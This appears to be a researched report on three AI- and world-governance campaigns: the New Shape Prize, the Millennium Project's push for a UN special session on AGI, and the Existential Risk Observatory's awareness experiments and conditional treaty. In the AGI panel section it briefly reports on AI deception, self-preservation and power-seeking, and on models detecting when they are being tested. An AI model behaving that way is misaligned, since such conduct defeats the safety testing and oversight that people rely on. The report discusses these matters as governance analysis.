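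The last of the three winners, *AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation* (Zanganehpour 2018), proposed a set of online tools that would use AI to organize public deliberation. Citizens would log in with a digital identity on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly, and could suggest policies anonymously. AI would help them with facts, wording and structure, and other users would debate the result. Another tool, similar to Pol.is, would search a large number of contributions for points on which opposing groups agreed. Simulators would estimate each option's costs and trade-offs. The most popular proposals would go to citizens' parliaments for cities, countries and the world.

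Zanganehpour was describing a plan, although parts of it already existed. One of the tools resembles Swae, a platform made by Zanganehpour's company. The AI parts of the plan were ambitious in 2018 but would be fairly easy to build now. People are still making similar arguments. Chowdhury makes one in *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation*, in response to a speech at Davos in January 2026. The harder problem is getting governments to do what the citizens decide, because they can ignore a good policy from a website as easily as they can ignore a treaty. Zanganehpour nonetheless expected the new institutions to influence governments at first and eventually replace them, because they would be cheaper and produce better policies.

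### From the prize to the Pact for the Future

After the ceremony, the foundation supported working groups to make the ideas more practical. One consisted of Lopez-Claros, Groff, Dahl and several new members. Another was Common Home of Humanity, the initiative behind another finalist, which wanted a legal framework for the whole planet. A third, Together First, also took part in their discussions. According to the International Environment Forum, the Charter group presented its proposals at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2018 and defended parts of them before outside reviewers in Stockholm in February 2019.

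Cambridge University Press published the group's book in January 2020, again under the title *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*. The book expanded on the entry and changed its voting proposal. The entry had relied on population to weight each country's vote, but the chapter *The General Assembly* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) proposed a formula with three variables.

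The working group also grew into the Global Governance Forum, a think tank that based its program on the proposal. One of its campaigns is for an international court that would try corrupt officials when their own countries will not. This is a much smaller goal than a world legislature, and probably more realistic. Groff later convened the Climate Governance Commission, which published its report, *Governing Our Planetary Emergency*, in 2023.

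World leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a long list of promises about international cooperation, at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024. Any effect of the prize on the pact is hard to find. The pact's section on transforming global governance covers reform of the Security Council, but governments had been discussing that for decades. Governments also promised to comply with the International Court of Justice's decisions in cases to which they are parties, which the UN Charter already required. The prize's winners had wanted to end a state's right to stay out of a case.

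Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026*, found that as of June 2026, money and political support for international organizations were falling fast and the UN's ability to make peace was often weak. They also found slow progress on several of the pact's goals, which governments are due to review by September 2028. The Security Council's five permanent members still have vetoes, and the UN still has no army of its own. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, published the report, and the Global Challenges Foundation helped pay for it.

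### Was a prize the right method?

Kyle Evanoff, a researcher at the US Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that a competition like this could reliably pick the best ideas. Evanoff argued in *Rise of the Prize* that a prize needs a goal that is only just achievable and an objective test of whether someone has achieved it. The Ansari XPRIZE, for example, offered $10 million for a privately financed spaceship that could carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million trying. One succeeded in 2004, and nobody had to judge how promising its design was.

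An essay contest has no such test, so judges have to predict how an institution that has never existed would work. Evanoff thought that even excellent judges would often get this wrong. *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026) similarly recommends prizes because they reward success and don't pay for untested solutions, but the New Shape Prize paid $1.8 million for three untested solutions.

The results mostly support Evanoff. A jury with a clear test could not easily have given equal prizes to a plan for replacing the Security Council and a plan that dismissed such reforms as hopeless. It would also have had a reason to check Samarasinghe's arithmetic. The rules required a design that major states could accept, but one winning design would have taken away their nuclear weapons.

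Objective criteria don't prevent every dispute. AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE 'Feed the next billion' finalists* reports on a competition for new foods that had pass/fail criteria but ended without awarding its $10 million grand prize. Four finalists protested that the rules promised the money to the highest scorers who met those criteria. XPRIZE replied that the criteria were deliberately rigorous and that it had never guaranteed an award. A clear winner also doesn't guarantee the larger benefit that a sponsor hopes for. Evanoff pointed out that Virgin Galactic, which built on the winning spaceship from 2004, had not flown any paying customers by 2018. It first did so in 2023. By that standard, it may be too early to dismiss the New Shape Prize for having changed no institutions in eight years.

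The best defense of the prize is that it was meant to find people and bring them together. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Prize Philanthropy* (2021) notes that competitions reach people a foundation would never have thought of funding, and that finding them is a primary goal of many competitions. Maria Ivanova, who chaired the New Shape jury, said at the ceremony that the prize had started a new community of "thinkers, advocates and doers".

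The New Shape Prize attracted people from outside the usual circles, but they did less well in the later rounds. Most of the winners were already insiders: a World Bank economist, an international lawyer, a former UN official and the head of a national UN association. Only Zanganehpour, an entrepreneur, was much of an outsider. Groff and Dahl already belonged to the International Environment Forum, so they did not meet through the prize.

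The prize was more useful for building a network. The Charter group found new members and a publisher, and its think tank was a lasting result. The group also gained an audience among diplomats. Sweden's deputy ambassador to the UN opened an event about the proposal in New York in 2018, according to the International Environment Forum's *Global Governance in an Age of Transition*. The Bahá'í International Community hosted the event, and a parliamentary group on the Bahá'ís heard the proposal in London, so the prize was probably not the only reason people listened. The foundation might have built a similar network by giving grants to a few reformers instead of asking thousands of people to write essays.

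UNA-UK's *UNA congratulates Executive Director on winning the 'New Shape' Prize* called the competition "inaugural", suggesting that more would follow, but the foundation does not appear to have held another.

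## How does the Millennium Project press the United Nations to govern AGI?

The Millennium Project wants the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It hopes the session will lead to a treaty and eventually a UN agency. The Assembly does not appear to have agreed to a special session. The UN has set up two new bodies for AI since the project began asking, but neither deals specifically with AGI.

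### A network of futurists

Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon founded the Millennium Project in 1996, after a feasibility study with the United Nations University. More than 70 local groups around the world, called "nodes", do much of its work by finding experts, holding discussions and translating reports.

The project organizes its research around 15 Global Challenges, including clean water, democratization, the status of women, organized crime, energy and global ethics. Only a few, such as climate change and armed conflict, could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. AI falls under the challenge on information technology. The project also publishes the *State of the Future* reports, which survey the world's prospects. The latest, version 20.0, has 555 printed pages, according to *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025).

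AGI is therefore one of the group's many interests, but Glenn has thought about AI for a long time and published a book on it in 1989.

### How a Delphi study works

The project's usual research tool is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. Gordon worked on one of the first large Delphi studies there.

Suppose an organizer asks 20 experts separately when AGI will arrive, then shows all of them the middle answer and the reasons people gave, without names. An expert who said 2060 may see that most of the others said about 2030, and can either change the answer or explain why the others are wrong. After two or three rounds, the answers usually move closer together. Because nobody knows who said what, a famous or forceful person is less likely to dominate.

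In the real-time version, the questionnaire stays open online for weeks instead of running in rounds, and participants can come back to read other people's answers and revise their own. The Millennium Project is running one now on how AGI might affect "social coherence" by 2035. It is due to close on December 31, 2026 (Di Berardo, 2026, *Deadline extended*).

The main weakness of both versions is that people can agree and still be wrong. They may move toward the middle because they have learned something or because they don't want to stand out, and the final numbers look the same either way. In the real-time version, the first people to answer also influence everyone after them, and anyone who never returns misses the later arguments.

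The results also depend on who takes part. To join the current Delphi study, people send Glenn a paragraph about their work, so the panel will mostly be people who already take AGI seriously. Such a panel is fine for collecting ideas, but its answers are poor evidence of what experts in general believe.

### From 22 questions to a book

The project's AGI study began with 22 questions about how to govern the technology. The first results came out in August 2023 and drew on 55 experts and leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were among them. The study defined AGI as AI that can handle new situations at least as well as humans.

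It is unclear how many of the 55 people answered the questions. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023) describes the results as a distillation of "interviews and collected insights", which could include remarks people had made elsewhere. A later press release, SAFN's *New Book Addresses Critical Challenges of Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), says Musk, Altman and Gates responded to the 22 questions. Neither release identifies who gave an interview. If the project took some answers from public statements, the quotations could still be accurate, but those people might never have seen the questions, and including their names would be little evidence of whether they support the project's proposals.

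According to the 2023 findings, companies were racing to build AGI for its benefits, and governments for the power it would bring them. Both had a shared interest in avoiding disaster, but distrust made cooperation hard. Enforcing global rules might take extraordinary powers, possibly including military ones, and it might be necessary to limit research until safeguards were ready.

For the second phase, the project's futurists wrote 40 possible regulations and five models of global governance, and a real-time Delphi panel rated them. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, 335 people from 65 countries took part. *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (Di Berardo, 2026) gives 225 experts from 65 countries, and the book's press release gives 47 countries. The smaller figures may leave out people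 who signed up but never finished, but the project has not explained the difference.

Of the five models, the panel preferred a "multi-stakeholder, hybrid (AI and human) governance system", according to *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* by Angelica (2024), an adviser to the project. Participants thought this model the most likely to keep AI consistent with human rights and well-being. Their high rating doesn't show that the model would work or that major governments would accept it. Glenn's later proposals to the UN don't give AI a share in governing.

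In the third phase, five writers each imagined how things might turn out by 2035. In "UN AGI Governance", the UN leads a system of rules at several levels. In "Too Little, Too Late", the world's institutions fail. The other three are "Humanity Gets Lucky", "ASI Awakens" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability) and "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister". The project released all three phases as one study in 2026.

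Glenn had already turned the first two phases into a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, which De Gruyter Brill published in 2025. The book also compares the experts' answers with answers from AI. Its press release quotes praise from Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the General Assembly, and from Jaan Tallinn and Lan Xue. Tallinn and Xue had served on an expert panel that Glenn chaired, and that panel reported to a council of former General Assembly presidents.

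### A panel for former presidents

The Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly has existed since 1992 and consists of former Assembly presidents. They meet every year to discuss how to help the UN and the current president. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), on the blog dw2, the futurist David Wood compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can amend and delay laws. The Council can only give advice. It cannot pass a UN resolution, call a session of the Assembly or bind any government.

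The Council invited Glenn to speak at its meeting in Seoul in the autumn of 2024. Its members then adopted a declaration that called for a panel of AGI experts, and they asked Glenn to help shape the panel's statement, according to Glenn (2024), in *Mini Trip Report Korea*. Glenn became the chair. The other eight members served in a personal capacity:

| Member | Country | Background |
|---|---|---|
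| Renan Araujo | Brazil | Research director, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Computer scientist; chair of the International AI Safety Report |
| Joon Ho Kwak | South Korea | Technical adviser, Korean AI Safety Institute |
| Stuart Russell | Britain and United States | Computer scientist at Berkeley; author of a standard AI textbook |
| Jaan Tallinn | Estonia | Founding engineer of Skype; co-founder of the Cambridge risk center |
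| Mariana Todorova | Bulgaria | Bulgaria's representative in UNESCO's intergovernmental group on AI ethics; chair of the Millennium Project's Bulgaria node |
| José Jaime Villalobos | Costa Rica | Lawyer at the Future of Life Institute |
| Lan Xue | China | Dean at Tsinghua University; chair of a national committee on AI governance |

This was an impressive group for a small think tank to bring together, especially since it included a senior adviser to the Chinese government, but it was not a balanced sample of expert opinion. The Spanish edition of their report, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), states that all the members thought AGI possible within the decade. The panel's terms of reference also required it to stress the urgency of the problem, and described a special session as probably the quickest and cheapest way to start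 a global discussion. The panel recommended such a session, and its members may well have agreed with the idea, but they did not arrive at it by comparing it with others.

The panel presented a first version to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025, and the final report came out on May 28. It defined AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence across a range of intellectual tasks, and named six dangers of leaving it ungoverned:

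- People could lose control of AGI and have no way to regain it.
- AGI could help governments or terrorists build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Swarms of autonomous weapons could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.
- Attackers could use it against power grids, banks, hospitals and other essential systems.
- A few countries or companies could gain enormous power, causing unemployment, damage to democracy and perhaps war.
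- AGI could develop its own goals and seek power over humans, or people could misuse it to cause mass harm.
- The world could miss out on AGI's benefits, such as better medicine and an end to poverty.

The first and fifth dangers both concern loss of human control, a risk that the Global Challenges Foundation left out of its latest report. As evidence, the panel cited deception and self-preservation in existing AI models. It gave no probabilities for any of the six dangers.

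### What the panel recommended

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and to consider four proposals there.

One proposal was a global observatory that would follow AGI research and warn governments of dangers early. Another was an international system for certifying AGI as safe. Certifiers would check that a system shared human values, stayed under control and did not deceive people. Nobody knows how to check this reliably, and testing is even less useful if the AI can tell that it is being tested. The panel itself wrote that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing the risks with high confidence, so it is hard to see how a certificate could show that a system is safe.

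The panel also proposed a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves the details to later agreements. The 1992 climate convention worked this way, and the Kyoto Protocol added specific targets five years later. An AGI convention would sort systems by risk. The least risky systems would need only common standards, others would need licenses, and governments might develop the riskiest together in joint laboratories. The treaty could also set red lines, or tripwires that trigger action when AI reaches a dangerous level. The conditional AI safety treaty that the Existential Risk Observatory promotes shares this idea.

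The last proposal was a feasibility study for a UN agency on AGI. People often suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, and the panel agreed that it was relevant but thought AGI would be much harder to manage. Glenn (2026) gave three reasons: uranium can't rewrite its own atomic code, it isn't smarter than people, and physicists understand nuclear reactions. Nuclear inspectors can also measure a country's uranium, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another in minutes. An AI agency would probably have to monitor the large data centers that train and run the models instead.

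The definition of AGI is a problem for the whole plan. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for the Council, divides AGI into an early stage that matches people at many tasks, a middle stage that improves itself by rewriting its own code, and a later stage that leads to superintelligence beyond human control. Glenn notes that some people think the early stage has already arrived. A treaty would have to specify which stages it covered, and companies would have a strong reason to say that their own systems had not reached them.

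### The campaign for a special session

The project began its public campaign before the panel existed. On September 9, 2024, it joined the World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation in sending an open letter to Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly. The 230 signatories wanted a group of willing countries to draft a convention on AI, with one section on today's narrower systems and another on AGI. They thought this could lead to a UN agency.

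After the panel finished its report, the Council submitted it to the Assembly's president, and the project's nodes helped translate it. The press sometimes overstated the report's authority. For example, NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* treated it as a warning from the United Nations. Most of the articles featured on the project's website came from people in its network.

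In September 2025, Glenn and Todorova met the Council in New York and joined a dinner with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new president. Glenn (2025) wrote in *Mini Trip Report* that the discussion included AGI governance and the idea of an AGI working group within the UN's new scientific panel. Glenn also expected to brief the UN's members, as a step toward a special session. The Council adopted a declaration that mentioned AGI.

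Six months later, on March 16, 2026, the Club of Rome, a group known for its 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, published an open letter signed by more than thirty people, including Glenn and two others from the Millennium Project. According to The Millennium Project's *Open Letter calling for an urgent UN Special Session on AGI* (2026), the signatories wanted a special session, immediate distribution of existing UN-level reports on AGI, more attention to AGI from the scientific panel, and the briefings for governments that the campaign was still seeking. Glenn complained in Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) that the panel would take a year to produce its first findings, but it published a preliminary report on July 1, less than four months later.

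Glenn briefed the Council of Presidents again in May 2026. The "For Discussion" items on his last slide included a special session and whether to write more Club of Rome letters. In October, the project's deputy director was still urging policymakers to consider a convention, a certification system and an agency.

The campaign's letters mostly went to people who cannot call a special session on their own. They were addressed to presidents of the Assembly, and the 2026 letter also went to the Secretary-General, the UN's technology envoy and the co-chairs of the scientific panel. These people could have encouraged governments to act, but under the UN Charter the Secretary-General calls a special session at the request of the Security Council or a majority of member states, which means at least 97 of the 193. Glenn knew he needed governments to make the request, and in 2025 he had asked supporters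 to write to their own foreign ministers. There seems to be no public list of countries that have agreed to request a session.

The United States would be an obstacle even if a majority agreed. In September 2026, President Trump told the Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A convention without the United States would not cover most of the computing power it was meant to govern, much as the Kyoto Protocol did not cover the largest emitter.

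### What the UN created instead

The UN has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society.

The Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its seven working groups cover the science of AI, its uses in society, economics, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and management. None is specifically about AGI. On a slide from May, Glenn quotes Bengio as calling this unfortunate. One group did look at misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. But Bengio said most members worried more about existing harms, inequality and human rights, and that both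 industry-linked and ordinary academics had resisted discussing more hypothetical risks.

Bengio expected the first report to mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The report turned out somewhat stronger. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes a warning that AI might do "catastrophic harm" by itself or in the hands of malicious people. Ressa had told the Assembly in June that because the members had to reach consensus, governments should treat their findings as "the floor of our concern", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

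In September, the scientific panel also issued a short brief on AI agents and the risk of losing human control, based on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is close to the early warnings that Glenn wanted from an observatory. However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs left policy recommendations out of their July report because they feared recommendations would politicize the evidence.

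The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was building their own capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as the gap between rich and poor countries, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children. These priorities make sense for countries that have few data centers and little influence over the companies building AGI, but they leave little room for Glenn's agenda. The next Dialogue is due in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorized any after that.

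| What the Millennium Project wants | Closest equivalent at the UN by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Special session of the Assembly on AGI | Global Dialogue, a two-day meeting on AI in general |
| AGI observatory with early warnings | Scientific panel, with yearly reports and occasional briefs |
| Certification of safe AGI | None |
| Framework convention on AGI | None |
| Feasibility study for an AGI agency | None, though a UN advisory body discussed an AI agency in 2024 |

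### Did the campaign influence the UN?

The Millennium Project can claim credit for the Council's work on AGI. The Council invited Glenn to speak, and at the same meeting it called for an expert panel, which it put him in charge of. This led to the panel's report and probably to the mention of AGI in the Council's 2025 declaration.

The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue had a different origin. *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* (Lennon, 2025) traces both to recommendations by the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. The Assembly decided to create them on September 22, 2024, as part of the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future. The project's open letter came 13 days before that decision, when the compact was almost finished, and the Council met in Seoul more than a month after it. The Assembly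 settled the details by consensus in August 2025.

Some of the same people were involved in Glenn's panel and the UN's work on AI. Tallinn sat on the UN advisory body, and Bengio moved from Glenn's panel to leading the UN's scientific panel. But Bengio already chaired the International AI Safety Report and advised the Secretary-General on science, so the UN knew of him independently of Glenn's panel. Glenn's panel expected its observatory to support the scientific panel, which the Assembly had already agreed to create.

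The dinner with Baerbock is a useful test because Glenn recorded a specific hope and the result is known. The scientific panel did not form a working group on AGI. When Baerbock introduced the panel's co-chairs to the Assembly in June 2026, she discussed deepfakes, hate speech, chatbots and teenage suicide, but not AGI. The project had written that its meetings in New York "significantly advanced international awareness and coordination on AGI". The project offered no measure of awareness, and these later events don't suggest much progress.

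The UN paid more attention to losing control of AI in the second half of 2026, but other causes seem more likely than pressure from the Millennium Project. The incident involving OpenAI gave the scientific panel something concrete to analyze. On September 23, the Security Council heard from Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Mike Pearl's 2026 report for Gizmodo. The Security Council had already met on AI in each of the previous three years, and Guterres had been warning the Assembly about it since 2017.

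The project's proposals may prove useful if governments become frightened enough to want a treaty. Diplomats would then need a draft quickly, and the panel's report gives them an outline. According to Glenn's slides, the detailed drafting is happening at the Future of Life Institute, where Villalobos leads it.

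## Does the Existential Risk Observatory's campaigning change what people think about AI?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a small group in Amsterdam, warns newspaper readers about AI. In its experiments, a single article or video led many people to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction, at least in the few minutes afterward. There is much less evidence that the change lasts or leads to better laws.

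### A broad name for a group that works on AI

Before Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in May 2021, he had started and sold a company that worked on smart charging for electric cars. The group funded itself at first. Its LinkedIn page lists two to ten employees.

The Existential Risk Observatory's first target was to increase the number of articles about existential risk in major Dutch news outlets by at least 25%. In a review of its first year, the group counted seven such articles in national newspapers that it had nothing to do with. It had added two opinion articles of its own, an increase of 29%, so it declared the target met. One of them appeared in the country's largest newspaper, which was impressive for a new charity. But the target measured only what the group published, not whether anyone read it.

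By November 2024, Barten could list four opinion pieces in TIME magazine, around 20 other media items and four public debates. The debates brought experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell together with journalists and members of parliament. Some took place shortly before international AI summits, and Barten believed these had helped make existential risk a bigger concern at the summits, but he gave no evidence for this. He announced the first of these debates on October 24, 2023, eight days before the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Governments had presumably settled most of the agenda by then.

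The group began by working on a wider range of dangers. Its 2021 conference included the head of a climate charity and a nuclear weapons activist, and it tried social media campaigns on climate change and pandemics as well as AI. Since then it has worked almost entirely on AI. All 17 titled posts that Barten published on the Effective Altruism Forum between March 2023 and January 2026 are about AI. Even when the group suggests research on climate and inequality, it treats them as possible effects of AI.

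Barten has been open about this when asking for donations. However, *Existential Risk Observatory*, the group's profile on the nonprofit website Idealist, still cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe from all causes within a century. Someone who knew only the group's name and profile might expect it to do a good deal of work on nuclear war.

### What one article does to a reader

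Alexia Georgiadis ran the Existential Risk Observatory's first experiment in December 2022. According to the organization's *Paper Summary* (2023), 500 American and Dutch adults took part, in ten groups of 50. Each group read one news article or watched one video about the dangers of AI. Before and afterward, participants listed three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the probability that AI would do so. Georgiadis counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it higher.

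By this measure, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked somewhat better than articles.

The experiment had no control group. Suppose someone lists nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, watches a clip about AI wiping out humanity, and then gets the same question again. If they write "AI" the second time, the clip may have persuaded them, or they may have paid attention and guessed what the researchers were looking for. A control group that watched something unrelated would at least have shown how much answers change when people answer twice.

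Each item was also tested on only 50 people, so a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and most of the differences between items could be chance. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and one reader of the results pointed out that its American users are unusually liberal and educated. This skew is more of a problem for estimating how large an article's effect would be on the general public than for telling whether it has any effect.

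Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted. The group cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. In its review of 2021, it had used a similar figure from research on newspaper opinion articles, in which 15 to 20% of readers changed their minds and about half of those changes lasted. In 2024, Barten told donors that the group's own articles led 34 to 50% of readers to connect AI with extinction for the first time, "of which about half remains over time". He did not explain where the second figure came from, but it seems to come from the earlier research. It may be roughly right, but people can keep an opinion for months and still forget which three disasters they once listed.

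In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. According to its *AI X-risk in the News*, an Economist item raised awareness in 52% of those who saw it, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News. The group suggested that trust in the outlet explained the difference, because more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist and fewer than two thirds trusted Fox. But the items also differed in content, and one of the Fox items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI.

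The largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction, 11 percentage points, followed a TIME article in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for shutting down advanced AI development. One of the smallest, about 4 points, followed an article that Barten himself wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The group deserves credit for publishing this.

A pilot study by Noah C. Wilson also found large immediate effects. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

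### A public talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book event in March 2026. A talk like this lasts longer than a news clip and lets the audience argue back. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

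About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, nearly the same increase as in Georgiadis's experiment but from a much higher starting level. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

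How much people already knew made a large difference:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern gives some support to Barten's strategy of reaching people who have never heard the arguments. However, people's estimates had no clear relation to how much they knew before the event, while afterward the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the people who knew the subject well. Some of the newcomers' change may therefore be the effect of hearing one good speaker, and it might fade as they learn more. The experts' answers are weak evidence either way, because only two of the ten changed their estimates.

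The Harvard study shares the main weaknesses of the Observatory's. It had no control group, and people answered as soon as the event ended. The audience had chosen to come to a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two researchers who measured its effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including that people may have felt social pressure to give higher answers.

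### From awareness to law

When Barten started the group, he expected awareness to bring more researchers, money and institutes into the field. By 2024 his main argument was about regulation. It depends on three claims:

1. People who know that AI could cause extinction will want their governments to act.
2. Governments will regulate AI if enough people want them to.
3. The regulation will reduce the risk.

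The best evidence for the claim about public demand comes from the April 2023 surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* surveyed 300 Americans about a pause of at least six months on training AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. After participants saw a news item, the share who wanted companies to pause rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government ban if companies refused rose from 22% to 35%. Participants also became somewhat more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on the question.

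Even right after the news item, most people did not say yes, though many said maybe. Agreeing with a pause in a survey takes no effort, but political demand requires people to care enough to write to a politician or change their vote. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

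Historical evidence supports the claim that public demand produces regulation, although campaigners sometimes get the history wrong. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on how to campaign about AI, credits movements such as Fridays for Future and Extinction Rebellion with making possible policies like the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but both movements began in 2018.

The evidence from AI legislation itself is mixed. Barten gave California's safety bill, SB 1047, as an example of a law that failed because the public did not see the problem. The bill passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. More public pressure might have changed his mind. A year later, the US House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws for ten years, though most Americans had not heard of the provision. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium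 by a 3-to-1 Margin*, voters rejected the idea once pollsters described it. The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, which fits Barten's theory, but state officials from both parties had also lobbied against it.

Awareness could also backfire if people who hear how powerful AI may become want their own country to get it first. Georgiadis found no increase in support for military involvement in AI development, which is mildly reassuring. Barten considered other side effects, such as panic and political polarization, before founding the group. He concluded from social media responses to earlier articles that these side effects were not a serious problem, but such responses come only from people who chose to comment.

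### The conditional AI safety treaty

Whether regulation would reduce the risk depends on what it requires. The group's main proposal is a treaty under which countries would let AI development continue but agree in advance to stop it when it becomes too dangerous. Barten introduced the idea in TIME in November 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews other proposals and then develops the idea in more detail.

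The treaty would start with a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, and models below the limit would not be audited under the treaty. Other proposals set limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Scholefield and colleagues left it to government AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, to choose the number and revise it.

The institutes would test each model above the limit during its development, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control or misuse, the government would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The TIME version would have stopped all potentially unsafe training in the country, not only work on the model that failed.

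Governments would check compliance by tracking sales of AI chips and looking for data centers using satellites and electricity use. Companies that rent out computing power would have to report how much each customer used. Inspectors could also visit sites, perhaps working for an international body so that rival countries would trust them more. The treaty would ideally cover military AI and would need both the United States and China to join.

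The hardest part is deciding when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues wrote that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but also that a pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the tests are inconclusive, the first rule would require the developer to stop, but the second would let it continue. Inconclusive results would probably be common. Scholefield and colleagues noted that even Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

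In TIME, Barten suggested allowing a general AI system if its developer could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which he gave as the standard for nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves fail, but there are no comparable records for AI escaping human control. It also isn't obvious that a limit set for reactor accidents should apply to human extinction. A system running at that limit for a century would have about a 0.2% chance of escaping control. With a hundred such systems whose risks were independent, the chance that at least one would escape is about 18%.

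The political obstacle is at least as large. A reader responding to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* compared the problem to climate talks, where the biggest polluters have resisted giving up their advantages. In *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* (2025), a South China Morning Post article, Barten urged the two countries' leaders to put the treaty on their agenda. The treaty also depends on suitable institutes already existing. Barten listed China among the countries that had one, but four months later he and his co-authors wrote that China had no official national institute, only several organizations doing similar work.

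### Would it work better to talk about jobs?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should mostly stop talking to the public about extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can imagine losing a child who became too attached to a chatbot far more easily than a superintelligence taking over the world. In 2025, online searches for "AI regulation" rose after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots, while searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low through years of expert warnings.

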